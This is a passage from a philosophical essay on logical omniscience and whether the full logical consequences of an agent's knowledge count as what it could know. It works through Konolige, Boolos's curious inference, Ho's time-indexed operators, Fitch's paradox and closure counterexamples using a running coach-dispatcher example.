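Kurt Konolige gave the capacity view a formal counterpart. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, describes robot agents that start with some beliefs in an internal language and have a process for deriving some, but not necessarily all, of their logical consequences. The model represents an agent by two things:

- a set of sentences Δ, which is its store;
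- a set of inference rules ρ, which may be incomplete, meaning that they may not be enough to derive everything that follows.

Let close(Δ, ρ) be the set of all sentences derivable from Δ using only the rules in ρ. The agent believes *p* if and only if *p* is in close(Δ, ρ).

The three dispatchers share Δ and differ in ρ. The first has no rules, so close(Δ, ρ) is just the six sentences in Δ. The second has only modus ponens, which adds three more sentences but not F, however much time or patience the dispatcher has. The third also has the rule for inferring *r* from "*p* or *q*", *p* → *r* and *q* → *r*, which adds F.

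If the rules are complete and never lead from truths to a falsehood, close(Δ, ρ) is Cn of the store, and the agent is logically omniscient again. If they are incomplete, the agent can hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything. Suppose a colleague adds "the bridge is not shut" to the store. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Cn of the store now contains every sentence in the language. The second dispatcher believes both that the bridge is shut and that it isn't, but does not draw unrelated conclusions from the contradiction. Kaplan and Schubert also let the modeller choose the reasoning mechanism, but theirs can be any finite computation that meets certain conditions.

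The model also shows that the line between facts and capacities can move. Give the second dispatcher one more sentence:

(D or E) → ((D → F) → ((E → F) → F))

This is a logical truth, so adding it leaves Cn unchanged. But the second dispatcher can now derive F. It has already derived "D or E", the first half of the new sentence, so modus ponens gives (D → F) → ((E → F) → F). D → F and E → F are both in the store, so two more uses of modus ponens give (E → F) → F and then F.

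Here a stored sentence makes up for a missing capacity. Achilles could not get this result because the Tortoise would not use modus ponens either. Carroll's regress therefore shows that an agent needs at least one capacity, but not that it needs a separate one for each kind of inference. Logicians have long used systems in which modus ponens is the only rule and axioms take the place of other rules. But the added sentence covers only one pair of roads. A dispatcher who faces a ferry strike next week will need another sentence, and there is no end to the sentences of this form. If the general pattern were stored instead, the dispatcher would need the ability to fill it in.

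### Boolos's curious inference

In Konolige's model, the agent believes whatever its rules yield, however long the derivation is. "A Curious Inference" (1987), by the American logician George Boolos, shows how long a derivation can be.

Boolos's argument has five premises. They are easiest to follow if we imagine a table of whole numbers with endless rows and columns, and suppose that some numbers are "marked":

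1. Every row begins with 2.
2. In the first row, each entry is 2 more than the one before it.
3. In every later row, each entry after the first comes from the row above. If the entry you have just reached is 8, say, the next one is the eighth entry of the row above.
4. The number 1 is marked.
5. If a number is marked, so is the next number.

The conclusion is that the fifth entry of the fifth row is marked. The table starts harmlessly:

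| | 1st entry | 2nd entry | 3rd entry | 4th entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of twos is 2 raised to the power of 2 raised to the power of 2, and so on. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has nearly 20,000 digits. The fifth entry of the fifth row is far larger than anything in this table.

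It is still easy to see that the conclusion follows, because premises 4 and 5 make every number marked, and whatever is in that position is a number. But this is hard to prove in first-order logic, the standard system, which has variables for individual things (here, numbers) but not for sets or properties of them. Roughly, a first-order proof has to start from "1 is marked" and apply modus ponens until it reaches the number in question. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) reports Boolos's result that any derivation in the first-order system he considered has at least as many symbols as the tower of 65,536 twos, so no person or machine could write one down. In second-order logic, which also has variables for sets, there is a proof that takes a page or two.

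The short proof depends on the principle of comprehension: for any condition one can state, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains the next number after each of its members. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof then runs like this:

1. By premises 4 and 5, the set of marked numbers is inductive, so everything in N is marked.
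2. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. In the first row, the entry at every position in N is also in N. The row begins with 2, and adding 2 to a member of N gives another member.
4. If this is true of one row, it is true of the next. That row also begins with 2, and each later entry comes from the row above, at a position that is in N.
5. Applying step 4 four times takes us to the fifth row. Its fifth entry is in N, and is therefore marked.

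Nobody has to calculate the entry. Both proofs have the same premises, and the conclusion is in Cn of those premises either way, since the gigantic first-order proof exists mathematically. The first-order reasoner therefore differs from the second dispatcher, whose rules never yield F. In Konolige's model, a first-order reasoner with a complete set of rules already believes Boolos's conclusion, even though it could not reach that conclusion before the end of the universe.

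Boolos concluded that, since people recognize so easily that the argument is valid, no standard first-order system can be a satisfactory idealization of how they recognize logical consequences. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives more everyday examples. One is that if there are 100 people in a room, and each lives in exactly one of the 99 houses in a street, then at least two share a house. Non-mathematicians find such inferences obvious, but Ketland estimates that the shortest first-order derivation that doesn't mention numbers or sets would probably have more than 100 million symbols.

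One can object that the second-order reasoner has more facts, namely that certain sets exist, rather than reasoning better from the same facts. Ketland notes that stronger systems usually come with stronger assumptions about what exists. Friedman (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, similarly suggests that the puzzle goes away if we regard the inference as part of mathematics more widely rather than logic.

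The objection has some force, but experiments with theorem provers suggest that it is incomplete. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic, where comprehension is in effect built in. The programs could not solve it without help. Several found the intermediate steps and the short proof by themselves once they were given two definitions, one of "inductive" and one of what it is for a table entry to be in the smallest inductive set. A single combined definition was also enough, and the prover E needed only a few milliseconds when given it as a lemma. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report that provers of this kind still do not generally produce such definitions unaided.

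A definition is only an abbreviation and contains no information about which numbers are marked. The programs had the premises and the rules from the start but lacked the idea of looking at N. This fits Rancourt's account of understanding better than Konolige's model, which does not distinguish having a rule from knowing where to apply it.

### What the capacities leave out

An agent can derive a conclusion without grasping why it is true. Suppose that only floods ever make a certain coach late. A dispatcher who hears that the coach is late can validly infer that the river is in flood, but the coach's lateness does not explain the flood. One can often infer in both directions when the explanation runs in only one, and the ability to infer validly is not enough to identify that direction.

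The third dispatcher could acquire every rule of classical logic and still be unable to answer a passenger who asks whether the coach would have been on time if the river had not flooded. In classical logic, an "if … then" sentence written with the arrow is true whenever its first half is false. Since A is in the store, Cn of the store contains both "if the river is not in flood, the coach is late" and "if the river is not in flood, the coach is not late". Answering the passenger requires information about what depends on what, and the six sentences don't contain it.

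The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two views of what people grasp when they understand something. They grasp either logical relations among their own beliefs or relations in the world, such as causation. The passenger's question supports the second view. Baumberger argues that grasping cannot be a feeling of sudden insight, because people can have that feeling without understanding and can understand without having it. Stephen Grimm suggests that to grasp how something works is to be able to anticipate how changes in one part would affect the others. If so, grasping is also a capacity, but not one for drawing logical consequences, and an agent could have all of Cn available to it and still lack this capacity.

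It is also unclear whether an agent must exercise a capacity for it to count toward understanding. Ryle emphasized that people exercise know-how in what they do, but a chess player keeps the ability to play while asleep. The accounts of Hills, Wilkenfeld and Rancourt require only that the person be able to do certain things. A third dispatcher has been too busy selling tickets to think about the roads. On these accounts, the dispatcher understands the timetable but does not yet explicitly know F.

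Capacities that work only some of the time are harder to classify. A student may reason by cases easily in a logic exam but never think of doing so at work. Rancourt admits to knowing the rules of chess but often losing to moves they allow. Rancourt can treat such lapses as a matter of reliability and let the context determine how much is enough, so the same person may count as understanding chess among beginners but not at a tournament. Konolige's model cannot represent these lapses, because a rule is either in ρ or not, and if it is, the agent already believes everything the rule yields.

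## Why read full logical consequence as what could be known?

Reasoning capacities differ between agents and can temporarily fail, but Cn of the store stays the same. Anyone who wants to keep Hintikka's model therefore needs to explain how Cn relates to the agent. One answer is that Cn contains what the agent could know. Hintikka came close to this answer in the book that introduced the model, but chose a different one.

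### Hintikka's defence of his rules

Suppose the dispatcher says, "I know everything in the store, but for all I know the coach will be on time." A slow reasoner could say this truthfully. Hintikka accepted that but did not think it refuted his rules. As Jago explains, he held that the statement is "indefensible" rather than inconsistent. If someone can show the dispatcher, by an argument the dispatcher would accept, that F follows from the store, the dispatcher would be irrational to go on denying knowledge of F.

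Hintikka added that the person would have reached the conclusion alone "if he had followed far enough the consequences of what he already knew". This is nearly the knowability reading, which is about what people could find out, but defensibility is about what they can reasonably go on saying after someone has corrected them.

Jago argues that defensibility does not justify Hintikka's rules. If a denial is indefensible when an acceptable argument could overturn it, the rules don't match the definition. Almost everyone accepts that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time, but this is not a truth of logic, so the rules do not imply that everyone knows it. The rules also imply that people know every logical consequence of what they know, even though some consequences are too long for anyone to read and a derivation may need rules of classical logic that some people reject.

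One can repair the definition by replacing "an argument the agent would accept" with "a proof". An agent then counts as knowing *q* whenever there is a proof of *q* from what it knows. This definition fits the rules only because it restates them, so it gives no reason to think that someone who knows the premises knows *q*. Roderick Chisholm was the first to notice the circularity, and Max Hocutt concluded that epistemic logic, understood this way, is not epistemic in any significant sense.

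The objection is weaker against the knowability reading, because that reading treats the proof as a route by which an agent could get from the premises to *q*. A defender of this reading still has to show that the agent could follow that route.

Hintikka discussed, but did not favour, a reading of K on which K*p* means "it follows from what the agent knows that *p*". Closure under consequence is obviously right on this reading, but K no longer describes anything the agent has or can do. Hintikka later gave up his defence of closure in terms of defensibility. In a 1975 paper, reprinted in Hintikka (1989), he calls the assumption of logical omniscience "obviously mistaken". He proposed instead to admit worlds that look possible to the agent but contain hidden contradictions. This allowed K to mean "knows" again, but required a different logic. Supporters of the knowability reading can cite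 a passage in Hintikka, but it was never his preferred view.

### Reasons to idealize

In his 1991 paper criticizing omniscience, Stalnaker also gives four reasons someone might idealize in this way: to isolate a mechanism, to simplify, to state a norm, or because nobody has a clear alternative.

Physicists ignore air resistance to isolate the effect of gravity. Cn can similarly isolate how an agent's information contributes to what it can find out. Suppose a fourth dispatcher reasons perfectly but has a store that lacks E → F. F does not follow from this store, since the coach might take the south road and arrive on time. More thinking will not help, so the dispatcher has to telephone someone. The first dispatcher, who can only recite, has all the information needed but cannot use it. Neither warns the passengers, but only the fourth needs more facts. If K means "could know by reasoning",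 the model captures this difference.

Simplifying is harmless when the details left out make little difference. Ho thinks treating agents as omniscient can be justified for "small worlds", where the reasoning is easy, or for agents with unlimited time. It is not justified for a chess player who has to move soon. Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, compares epistemic logic to the idealized models of science, which describe something without being accurate in every detail. How much inaccuracy matters depends on what the model is for. Kasbergen (2017), in *Abstractions and Idealisations in Epistemic Logic*, found that epistemic logicians rarely write this down, and interviewed ten researchers, who disagreed greatly about the field's practice.

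On the knowability reading, the model describes what the dispatcher could know rather than what the dispatcher currently knows, so the dispatcher's slowness does not make the model inaccurate. But the model no longer predicts what the dispatcher will tell the passengers, since that also depends on whether the dispatcher has the time and ability to work out what follows.

As Schwarz describes, Bayesian models of belief treat all of an agent's information as instantly accessible. A more realistic model would drop this assumption, ideally without guessing how the agent's mind works. Schwarz is not sure that this is possible, because failures to access information may depend on lower-level facts that have no simple description in terms of beliefs. If so, people will probably keep using the idealized model for lack of a better one. That is a reason to tolerate the idealization but not to believe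 it. It does not show that the knowability reading is correct, although it gives people a reason to look for something that the model describes accurately.

### Ought to know or could know

The remaining reason on Stalnaker's list is to state a norm. On this reading, K describes what an ideally rational agent would know. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies defends a strong version, on which ideal rationality requires logical omniscience.

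Smithies starts from theories on which a rational person's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. Under those laws, every logical truth has a probability of 1, and a consequence is never less probable than the proposition it follows from. A rational person must therefore be certain of every logical truth, including those nobody has thought of. Smithies takes this as a true claim about how we ought to reason, rather than dismissing it as a side effect of convenient mathematics, as when ecologists treat the number of animals in a population as continuous.

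Richard Foley objects that if ignorance of logic departs from ideal rationality, ignorance of everyday facts should too, and nobody believes that it does. Smithies replies by imagining a demon that makes falsehoods seem true. Someone the demon deceives about their surroundings can still be perfectly rational, but if the demon makes them believe contradictions, it seems to have damaged their rationality.

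This reply is persuasive for gross errors, but less so for a mathematician who has not yet found a difficult proof, whom we would not normally call irrational. Smithies therefore distinguishes ordinary standards of rationality, which allow for human limitations, from ideal standards, which don't. Others think that these limitations affect what rationality requires in the first place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* suggests that if experiments showed that people cannot check even twelve beliefs for consistency at once, rationality might not require them to.

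The knowability reading avoids this dispute. The dispatcher could work out that either the coach will be late or the moon is made of cheese, but this reading doesn't require us to think that the dispatcher ought to do so, or is less than ideal for not doing so.

The knowability reading demands more in another respect. According to Smithies, the logical fact itself justifies us in believing a logical truth, and reasoning or experience only enables us to use that justification. On this account, an agent could have justification for believing a logical truth that no reasoning would ever lead it to. Having that justification is not enough to make the truth knowable. Someone who claims that the agent could know it has to explain how the agent could come to know it.

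### What exactly is the claim?

"Could know" is vague, since in some sense the dispatcher could know anything that a driver might report by telephone. Holliday (2012), in *Knowing What Follows*, makes it more definite by considering the set of propositions that an agent either knows or could know "without further empirical investigation". According to the principle of full epistemic closure, this set is closed under logical consequence, including consequence from several premises together. Holliday examines the principle but argues for less than full closure.

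The dispatcher may therefore think for as long as necessary and use any amount of paper, but may not look out of the window. The phrase "several premises together" is essential because no single sentence in the store is enough to derive F.

The principle starts from what the agent *knows*. A store may contain falsehoods, and falsehoods can have false consequences, which nobody could know. So we can read Cn of a store as knowable only if the agent knows every sentence in the store. From here on, I assume the dispatcher does.

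The principle also concerns each consequence separately, so it does not imply that the dispatcher could ever know all of them together. There are infinitely many, and a dispatcher who works out one sentence a minute will have worked out only finitely many at any time. In *Explicit knowledge and reasoning actions*, Ho similarly allows that an agent may know all logical truths in principle, although in reality it never knows them all explicitly at once.

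The principle also doesn't imply that the agent could know *only* the consequences. Someone who knows that a scarf is red all over could know, without looking again, that it isn't green all over, though as Jago's example shows, this doesn't follow by logic alone. So Cn of what an agent knows is at most part of what it could know by thinking. Changing the model's possibilities could bring the two closer. Smithies describes a proposal by David Chalmers to use only those possibilities that ideal reasoning without experience cannot conclusively rule out. This would presumably exclude a scarf that is both red and green all over.

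### Joining proofs together

The main argument for closure is that finite proofs can be joined to make longer finite proofs. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Suppose the dispatcher has one proof that ends in *p* and another that ends in *p* → *q*. The dispatcher can write the second below the first and add *q* by modus ponens. The combined list is still finite, so it is a proof of *q*. The same method works for any finite number of premises.

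It matters that derivations can be any length. If the dispatcher could take at most three steps, "D or E" would be reachable, since it takes exactly three. F follows in one step from "D or E" and two sentences in the store, but it would be unreachable because deriving it from the start takes four. The set of sentences the dispatcher can derive in three steps or fewer is therefore not closed, even under the dispatcher's own rules. Raising the limit to four would include F, but a longer chain of conditionals would cause the same problem. With no limit, any sentence that follows in one step from reachable sentences is also reachable.

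This is a good reason to treat what an agent could know differently from what it does know. What an agent knows depends on how far it has reasoned. An agent one step short of a conclusion does not yet know it, but that does not make the conclusion unknowable.

### Knowledge within x units of time

Ho turns this idea into a logic, using an operator with a time attached. Kˣ*p* means that if the agent tries to establish *p* from what it knows now, it will succeed within x units of time. Time comes in whole units: 0, 1, 2 and so on. If each inference takes the third dispatcher one unit, and the dispatcher can pick the right inferences, then:

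- K⁰A
- K¹B
- K²C
- K³(D or E)
- K⁴F

K⁰*p* is explicit knowledge, because the agent needs no time to reach *p*. For Kˣ*p* with a larger x, the agent must have suitable rules and be able to choose the steps that lead to *p* in time, but it need not take those steps. K⁴F is still true even if the third dispatcher never works out F because nobody asks whether the coach will be late.

Ho writes ∃x Kˣ*p*, "for some x, the agent can know *p* within x units", to express that the agent can eventually reach *p*. Ho also lets the agent find things out by observing, looking them up or asking an expert, so we have to restrict the operator to reasoning to match Holliday's formulation.

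The system contains classical propositional logic, the arithmetic of addition, modus ponens, and the following principles:

- **KA1:** (∃x Kˣ*p* ∧ ∃y Kʸ(*p* → *q*)) → ∃z Kᶻ*q*. If the agent can reach *p*, and can reach *p* → *q*, it can reach *q*.
- **KA2:** Kˣ*p* → Kʸ*p*, whenever x is less than y. Whatever the agent can do in four minutes, it can do in nine.
- **KR:** if *p* is a theorem of the system, so is ∃x Kˣ*p*. The agent can reach every theorem.

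From these, Ho proves that what the agent can reach is closed under consequence. Suppose *q* follows from *p*, so that *p* → *q* is a theorem.

1. By KR, the agent can reach the theorem: ∃z Kᶻ(*p* → *q*).
2. KA1 is equivalent to ∃z Kᶻ(*p* → *q*) → (∃x Kˣ*p* → ∃y Kʸ*q*).
3. Modus ponens gives ∃x Kˣ*p* → ∃y Kʸ*q*.

So if the agent can reach *p*, it can reach *q*. This includes the case where the agent already knows *p* explicitly.

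The proof has the same form as the proof of logical omniscience. If we replace K with ∃x Kˣ in axiom K and in necessitation, we get KA1 and KR. The standard logic therefore still holds, but it describes what the agent can find out. Explicit knowledge need not follow these rules. In Ho's system, an agent can explicitly know *p* and *p* → *q* but not *q*, or explicitly know nothing.

KA1 does not determine how large z is, so the agent may need a very long time. For particular kinds of question, Ho suggests estimating the time using complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. If questions of length *l* take *f*(*l*) steps to answer, the agent should need at most *c* × *f*(*l*) units of time, where *c* depends on how fast it works. The estimated time can be finite but far too long in practice, as with the first-order derivation of Boolos's conclusion.

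### What the axioms assume about the agent

The proof depends on the axiom KA1, which is a strong assumption. Ho supports it by adding derivation times. If the agent can derive *p* in x units of time and *p* → *q* in y units, it can derive either of them in x + y units, and once it has both it can infer *q*. But an agent may be able to derive either one without being able to hold both at once. A dispatcher with a very poor memory and a slate with room for only one result would have to erase *p* to work out *p* → *q*, and erase *p* → *q* to work out *p* again. They could never combine the two premises, so KA1 is false of this dispatcher.

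The assumption is easier to see in Ho's other system, which names the agent's inferences instead of timing them. If ⟨MP⟩ means "after some use of modus ponens", an agent that can use the rule satisfies this axiom:

(K*p* ∧ K(*p* → *q*)) → ⟨MP⟩K*q*

Such steps can be chained. If the third dispatcher knows each sentence in the store, chaining the steps gives ⟨MP; MP; MP; cases⟩KF. In *Explicit knowledge and reasoning actions*, Ho points out that such chains assume the agent remembers earlier results until it needs them, and therefore adds axioms under which knowledge persists from one step to the next.

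These axioms cannot apply to every sentence. "It is now ten o'clock" soon becomes false, so nobody can go on knowing it. The agent's own reasoning can also make a sentence false. Before deriving F, the dispatcher may know that "I do not know that the coach will be late" is true, but by the end of the derivation that sentence is false. Ho therefore restricts persistence to sentences that neither time nor the agent's own reasoning can make false.

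KR is also a strong assumption, because it implies that every agent can reach every theorem. One theorem is the long conditional that let the second dispatcher derive F without reasoning by cases. The second dispatcher cannot derive that conditional with modus ponens alone, and the first dispatcher cannot derive anything. If "can" means "can with its current capacities", then KR is false of both. All three dispatchers could know F only in the more generous sense introduced at the beginning, which allows any correct rules.

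Ho's axioms are therefore best read as describing agents that have a complete set of rules, can keep their results, and never run out of time. Closure is very plausible for such agents. People with pencil and paper resemble them much more than they resemble agents who already know every consequence.

### What the argument needs from logic

So far the argument shows that whatever is *provable* from provable things is itself provable. But the claim is about logical consequence, which is defined without reference to proofs. The argument therefore supports the claim only if every logical consequence has a proof, and whether that is true depends on the logic.

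The dispatcher's store uses propositional logic, where a truth table always settles whether a sentence follows. The table may be impractically large, since *n* letters give 2ⁿ combinations to check.

First-order logic adds "every" and "some", so a sentence may have infinitely many cases to check. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every first-order consequence has a finite proof, a result called the completeness theorem. Since a finite proof can use only finitely many premises, a consequence of infinitely many premises already follows from finitely many of them.

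The theorem supports the knowability reading because it means that if *q* follows from an agent's premises, a proof of *q* not only exists but can be found. The agent can write out all possible proofs from its premises in order of length and check each one until it reaches a proof of *q*. This may take a lot of time and paper, but it requires no insight. Ho relies on the similar fact that an algorithm can generate all the theorems of the time-indexed system, so an agent with a suitable theorem prover will eventually reach any given theorem.

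The search cannot always show that *q* does not follow. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no algorithm settles this for every first-order sentence. If the agent has searched for ten years without finding a proof, there may be none, or it may be the next one on the list. Searching for a proof of not-*q* at the same time helps only if not-*q* follows. Often neither *q* nor not-*q* follows, as with D and the dispatcher's store. A table shows this in the dispatcher's case, but in first-order logic both searches may go on for ever.

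This is consistent with closure, which covers only the sentences that do follow. But it means that an agent may be unable to find out which sentences it could know. For example, a mathematician who has failed to prove a conjecture from the usual axioms may have no way of telling whether to keep trying.

Second-order logic is a more serious problem for the claim. Its variables for sets range over all sets of the things under discussion, and with that interpretation, no sound proof system that a machine could check can prove every second-order consequence. A few second-order axioms describe the whole numbers so exactly that every truth of arithmetic follows from them. If such a system could prove every consequence, a machine could list all the truths of arithmetic by listing proofs, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 rules out. Boolos's inference has a short second-order proof, so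 it is not an example of the problem. But the argument from joining proofs gives no reason to think that an agent could know the consequences that such a system cannot prove.

Some second-order consequences need infinitely many premises. Take the premises "there is at least one thing", "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things", and so on without end. Together they imply that there are infinitely many things, which second-order logic can express in a single sentence. No finite number of the premises implies it, so no finite proof can derive it from the premises alone. A person who sees the pattern will still draw the conclusion, but only by also using the knowledge that the list never stops.

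## Does what could be known really include every logical consequence?

Even when a consequence has a finite proof, an agent that completes the proof may not come to know the consequence. Carrying out the reasoning can make one of the premises false, or give the agent a good reason to stop believing one. Philosophers mostly discuss such cases using the phrase "in a position to know". Someone is in a position to know something if nothing prevents them from knowing it, whether or not they know it yet.

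### The uncounted books

Heylen, in *Being in a position to know and closure*, proves that this notion is not closed under modus ponens. In the example, adapted from Timothy Williamson, an office contains an even number of books. The owner has never counted them, so doesn't know that the number is even, and is aware of not knowing it.

The owner is in a position to know that the number is even, since getting up and counting would settle it. The owner is also in a position to know "I do not know that the number is even", because the owner knows this already. Now suppose that being in a position to know is closed under modus ponens. The sentence "if *p*, then if *q*, then *p* and *q*" is an easy tautology, so we can assume that the owner is in a position to know it too. Two uses of modus ponens then give the conclusion that the owner is in a position to know this:

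The number of books is even, and I do not know that it is even.

But the owner cannot know it:

1. If the owner is in a position to know the conjunction, there is a possible situation in which the owner knows it.
2. Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both halves. In that situation, the owner knows that the number is even, and also knows "I do not know that the number is even".
3. Nobody can know a falsehood, so in that situation the owner does not know that the number is even.
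4. The owner therefore both knows and does not know that the number is even, which is a contradiction.

Keeping closure would mean accepting that people who are in a position to know that they don't know something are never in a position to know it. If you noticed that you had not counted your books, you would not be in a position to know how many you have, which Heylen rightly calls absurd.

But counting books is an observation, and the knowability reading covers only what an agent could find out by reasoning. In *Modal Epistemology*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2018) give a version that needs no observation. Someone wonders whether there is a prime number between *j* and *k* and has no opinion. Knowing something requires believing it, so they can infer that they don't know there is such a prime. But there is one, and they would find an easy proof if they thought a little longer.

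In general, suppose an agent knows some axioms and has not yet derived a theorem T from them. It also knows that it does not know T. This sentence then follows from what it knows:

(M) T, and I do not know T.

The agent could know T and already knows the other half of M, but it cannot know M. Full closure is therefore false as it stands, and more time, more paper or better rules of inference would not change that. The counterexample does not need advanced mathematics. If the third dispatcher has been too busy to think about the roads and realizes this, "the coach will be late, and I do not know that it will" follows from what the dispatcher knows.

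The argument from joining proofs gives a correct derivation of M. The agent derives T, adds the premise "I do not know T", and joins the two with "and" to get M. But once the agent knows T, the added premise is false. So far, "could know" has meant only that some correct reasoning leads to a sentence. M meets that condition, but nobody in the agent's position could know it.

### Fitch's paradox

The American logician Frederic Fitch published a closely related argument in 1963 against the claim that every truth is knowable. Suppose there is some truth *p* that nobody knows. Then "*p*, and nobody knows *p*" is also true, so by the claim somebody could know it. But the steps used for the books show that nobody could. So if all truths are knowable, all truths are already known, a result called Fitch's paradox. *Concepts of Knowability* (Heylen and Morales Carbonell, 2023) lists four responses: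 accept the result, revise the logic, restrict the claim to certain truths, or define "knowable" differently.

The knowability reading is much weaker than Fitch's target, the claim that every truth can be known. It concerns only what follows from an agent's knowledge, and does not imply that anyone could find out how many pebbles lay on a beach before there were people. But sentences of the same form are counterexamples to both claims.

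The best reply takes account of time. Suppose the agent does not know T at noon and finds a proof at five past. It can then know that at noon T was true and it did not know T. In 2017 Holliday used this idea to define something as knowable if someone could later know that it was true before. Hawke and colleagues make a similar point about sentences like M. The agent can learn what M expresses at noon, for example from someone else's testimony. But it cannot keep using the same words for it, because "I do not know T" now describes its new state and is false.

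This is a good answer to M, because the agent can come to know the conjunction if we write the time into the sentence. But it fails for some variants. Rossi (2025), in *Modelling the epistemic states of non-ideal agents*, notes that Sven Rosenkranz uses "no one ever knows *p*" as the second half of the conjunction. Suppose an agent has given up mathematics for good and knows that it will never know T. Then "T, and I never know T" follows from what it knows, but it could not know this at any later time. A defender of the knowability reading has to exclude premises like "I will never know T", much as Ho excluded from the axioms about memory sentences that an agent's own reasoning can make false.

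### Everything is as it actually is

One could try to avoid M by denying that people who know a conjunction always know both halves. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne find that principle plausible but not secure enough to rely on, and in *Being in a position to know* (2022) they argue against closure without it. They use a sentence that has nothing to do with anyone's ignorance:

(W) Everything is as it actually is.

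When philosophers use "actually" in this way, it refers to the real world even in talk about what might have happened. "Frank's yacht could have been longer than it actually is" compares an imagined yacht with the real one. W is a trivial logical truth, because it compares the real world with itself. But what W expresses could very easily have been false. If one more raindrop had fallen this morning, things would not have been as they actually are.

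W is therefore true only in the real world, so it can be known only there. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne describe such truths as ones that "you only get one shot at knowing". Someone who never in fact knows W could not have known it, because knowing it would have required things to be different, and then W would have been false. The same is true of any conjunction that includes W.

Suppose the third dispatcher never gets round to working out F ("the coach arrives late"). Suppose also that the dispatcher could know every logical truth and whatever follows by modus ponens from things the dispatcher could know.

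1. The dispatcher could know F.
2. Since W is a logical truth, so is F → (W and F). The dispatcher could therefore know this conditional.
3. By modus ponens, the dispatcher could know "W and F".
4. There is therefore a possible situation in which the dispatcher knows "W and F".
5. Since W is true only in the real world, that situation is the real one. The dispatcher therefore does know "W and F".

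But the dispatcher has never thought about F. If we add that people who know a conjunction know both halves, the dispatcher also knows F itself. The argument works for any sentence in place of F, so it would erase the difference between what an agent could know and what it does know, which the knowability reading was supposed to preserve.

The fragility of W is also a problem for the assumption that an agent could know every logical truth. Let L be a logical truth that the dispatcher never works out. "W and L" is also a logical truth, but because the dispatcher never in fact knows it, the dispatcher could not have known it.

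One could object to the argument by denying step 4. On this view, what an agent could know is what it would know if it were perfectly rational, whether or not a perfectly rational agent is possible. Physicists learn from imagining frictionless surfaces, and they might do so even if such surfaces were strictly impossible.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne answer that this idealization is incoherent, not just unattainable. Suppose the dispatcher knows "I do not know L", where L is a logical truth. If the dispatcher could know every logical truth and everything they already know, then a perfectly rational dispatcher would have to know both L and that they do not know L, which is a contradiction. Someone could reply that the ideal dispatcher would give up "I do not know L". But then the real dispatcher knows something that, on this definition, they could not know.

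They also reject the milder suggestion that logical omniscience is a harmless idealization. A false assumption may be harmless for some purposes, but not for studying the relation between what an agent knows and what it could know.

A better defence is to consider only consequences that can be stated without the word "actually", so that W does not arise. Neither the dispatcher's store nor the axioms of arithmetic contain the word. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne would rightly object that the general principle is still false. But few people need a theory of knowability to cover the claim that everything is as it actually is, so the defender loses little by excluding such sentences.

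### How Beth loses a theorem

Hawke and colleagues describe a case that remains a problem even if we leave out "actually" and the agent's own ignorance. Beth knows Theorem 1 because her tutor, whom she has good reason to trust, told her it is true. She also believes Theorem 2 because her professor, whom she trusts equally, told her so. The professor has made a rare mistake, and Theorem 2 is false. After painstaking reasoning, Beth proves that the two theorems cannot both be true.

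Theorem 1 and Beth's proof together imply that Theorem 2 is false. But Beth has no good reason to trust the tutor over the professor, so she sensibly concludes that the tutor may have been wrong and stops believing Theorem 1. She therefore no longer knows Theorem 1, and she has not learned that Theorem 2 is false. Hawke and colleagues see no interesting sense in which she potentially knew that Theorem 2 was false, even before she found the proof.

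One reply is that if the falsity of Theorem 2 follows from axioms Beth knows, she could prove it directly instead of relying on the tutor. Hawke and colleagues themselves accept closure for what is a priori, meaning what one can know without relying on experience. If some axioms are a priori, and one can show a priori that something follows from them, then it is also a priori. So Beth's case does not threaten the claim that mathematicians could know whatever follows from their axioms.

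Everyday knowledge is less well protected against misleading evidence. In another of their examples, Mary knows that her tax return has no mistake because she was very careful. Her very reliable accountant has reported a mistake, but this time he is wrong. It follows from what Mary knows that the accountant's report is wrong. But when she considers everything together, she should doubt her own checking, and there are no axioms from which she could prove that the return is correct.

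Mary could refuse to change her mind, reasoning that if there is no mistake on the return, any evidence of one is misleading and she can ignore the accountant. Saul Kripke pointed out that this reasoning would let people dismiss any future evidence against anything they know. As Alspector-Kelly says, people surely should not do that. One could also deny that Mary ever knew the return was correct, given the evidence against it. But people often have some misleading evidence that they have not yet put together with the rest, so this would mean they don't know many of the things we ordinarily take them to know.

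A more promising response adds a condition. John Hawthorne's version of closure covers only people who deduce the conclusion competently and keep their knowledge of the premise throughout. Beth loses hers, so she is not a counterexample. But whether an agent keeps its knowledge of a premise depends on its other beliefs, including false ones. Two people could therefore know exactly the same sentences but differ in what they could learn from them, because only one has listened to a mistaken professor.

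### Knowing the premise but not the conclusion

Beth stops knowing her premise, and most people who fail to know a consequence have not deduced it. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick argued for the more radical claim that someone can keep knowing a premise while correctly deducing a conclusion from it, believe the conclusion for that reason, and still not know it. If they are right, an agent could derive some consequences but could not come to know them that way.

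In Dretske's best-known example, a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra and knows that it is one. Zebras are not mules, so it follows that the animal is not a mule disguised as a zebra. But the visitor has only looked at it, and a well-disguised mule would look the same. Dretske thought it obvious that the visitor cannot learn just by looking that the animal is not a disguised mule.

Nozick proposed that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. He later restricted this condition to beliefs formed by the same method. If the animal were not a zebra, it would probably be something like a rhino, and the visitor would notice. But if it were a disguised mule, the visitor would still believe it was not one.

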